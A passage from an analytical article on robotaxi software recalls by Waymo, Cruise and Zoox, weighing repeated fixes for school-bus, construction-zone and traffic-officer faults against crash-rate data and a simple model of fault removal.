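| Waymo: officers directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The school-bus fix seems to have removed only one of several causes of the problem. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school districts in Austin and Atlanta had counted 26 incidents between them by 5 December 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's district recorded five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the changes, although Waymo believed the update made its cars better than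 human drivers at stopping for buses. Later work may have been more effective. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Waymo twice took corrective action after incidents in construction zones, and more incidents followed each time. After the April incidents, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. After the May incidents, it restricted driving again and released new software in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the latest incidents had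 come after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The same article says Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

Waymo confirmed that it filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November, along with one on manual traffic control, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each covers 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for closed lanes is still in development, so Waymo has stopped using freeways. The other recall follows a crash at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a Waymo car stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and rolled forward into another vehicle.

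That crash involved almost the opposite error from Cruise's collision with the bus. Cruise's software used old information about a hidden section of the bus for too long, while Waymo's apparently discarded an instruction from a hidden officer too soon. A blanket rule to rely less on stored information would have helped in the Cruise case but made the Waymo crash more likely.

Zoox's later recalls concern different faults. Its cars could lose track of a person lying beside the vehicle (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025)), and they crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025)). In June 2026, a Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026)).

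### Does fixing faults one by one converge?

Suppose fault $i$ causes an incident at a rate $\lambda_i$ per mile, and engineers remove each fault completely the first time it appears. After $M$ miles, the expected rate of incidents is

$$R(M) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i M}.$$

A system with 100 faults that each appear once in 10 million miles and 1,000 that each appear once in a billion would at first have 110 incidents every 10 million miles. That rate would fall to about 10 after 50 million miles, 8 after 200 million, and just under 4 after a billion. It drops quickly early on because the more common faults are fixed first, and then it flattens.

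Real fixes are less reliable than this. A software change caused the school-bus fault, so engineers can introduce new faults while removing old ones. A fault can also remain after the first attempt to correct it, as happened in construction zones. Convergence therefore depends on fixes that cover a whole class of situations and on regression tests that catch new faults before release.

Crash rates support the hopeful reading that recalls are a sign of Waymo finding and correcting faults while its cars get safer overall. According to NPR, Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians, and analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI supported its claim to be safer. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had data from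 170 million driverless miles, on which it was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, almost the same ratio as the 92 per cent reduction. Rivers gives a more recent company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo also put more cars on the road there.

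The evidence can also be read less hopefully, because crash rates count passing a school bus or entering a construction zone only if the car hits something. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision, but by the rule used above, that result is compatible with a collision in up to 24 per cent of such incidents. Recalls also haven't become clearly rarer per mile. Waymo filed three of the recalls in the table during roughly its first 100 million driverless miles and five since, over a distance that was probably somewhat longer. That comparison is rough, because the number of filings also depends on how closely regulators look and how readily the company reports.

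Both readings can be true, because removing the more common faults can make the average mile much safer even while rare ones remain and some fixes fail. The crash data are good evidence about average safety, but they can't show that any particular fix worked.

School buses and roadworks are common enough that a failed fix would show up within weeks or months. Angled tows are rarer. At 2 million miles a week and one such tow in 10 million miles, the fleet would meet about ten a year. If the 2023 update still failed on one in ten of them, the fleet would hit a towed pickup about once a year, with a one-in-three chance of hitting none in a given year.
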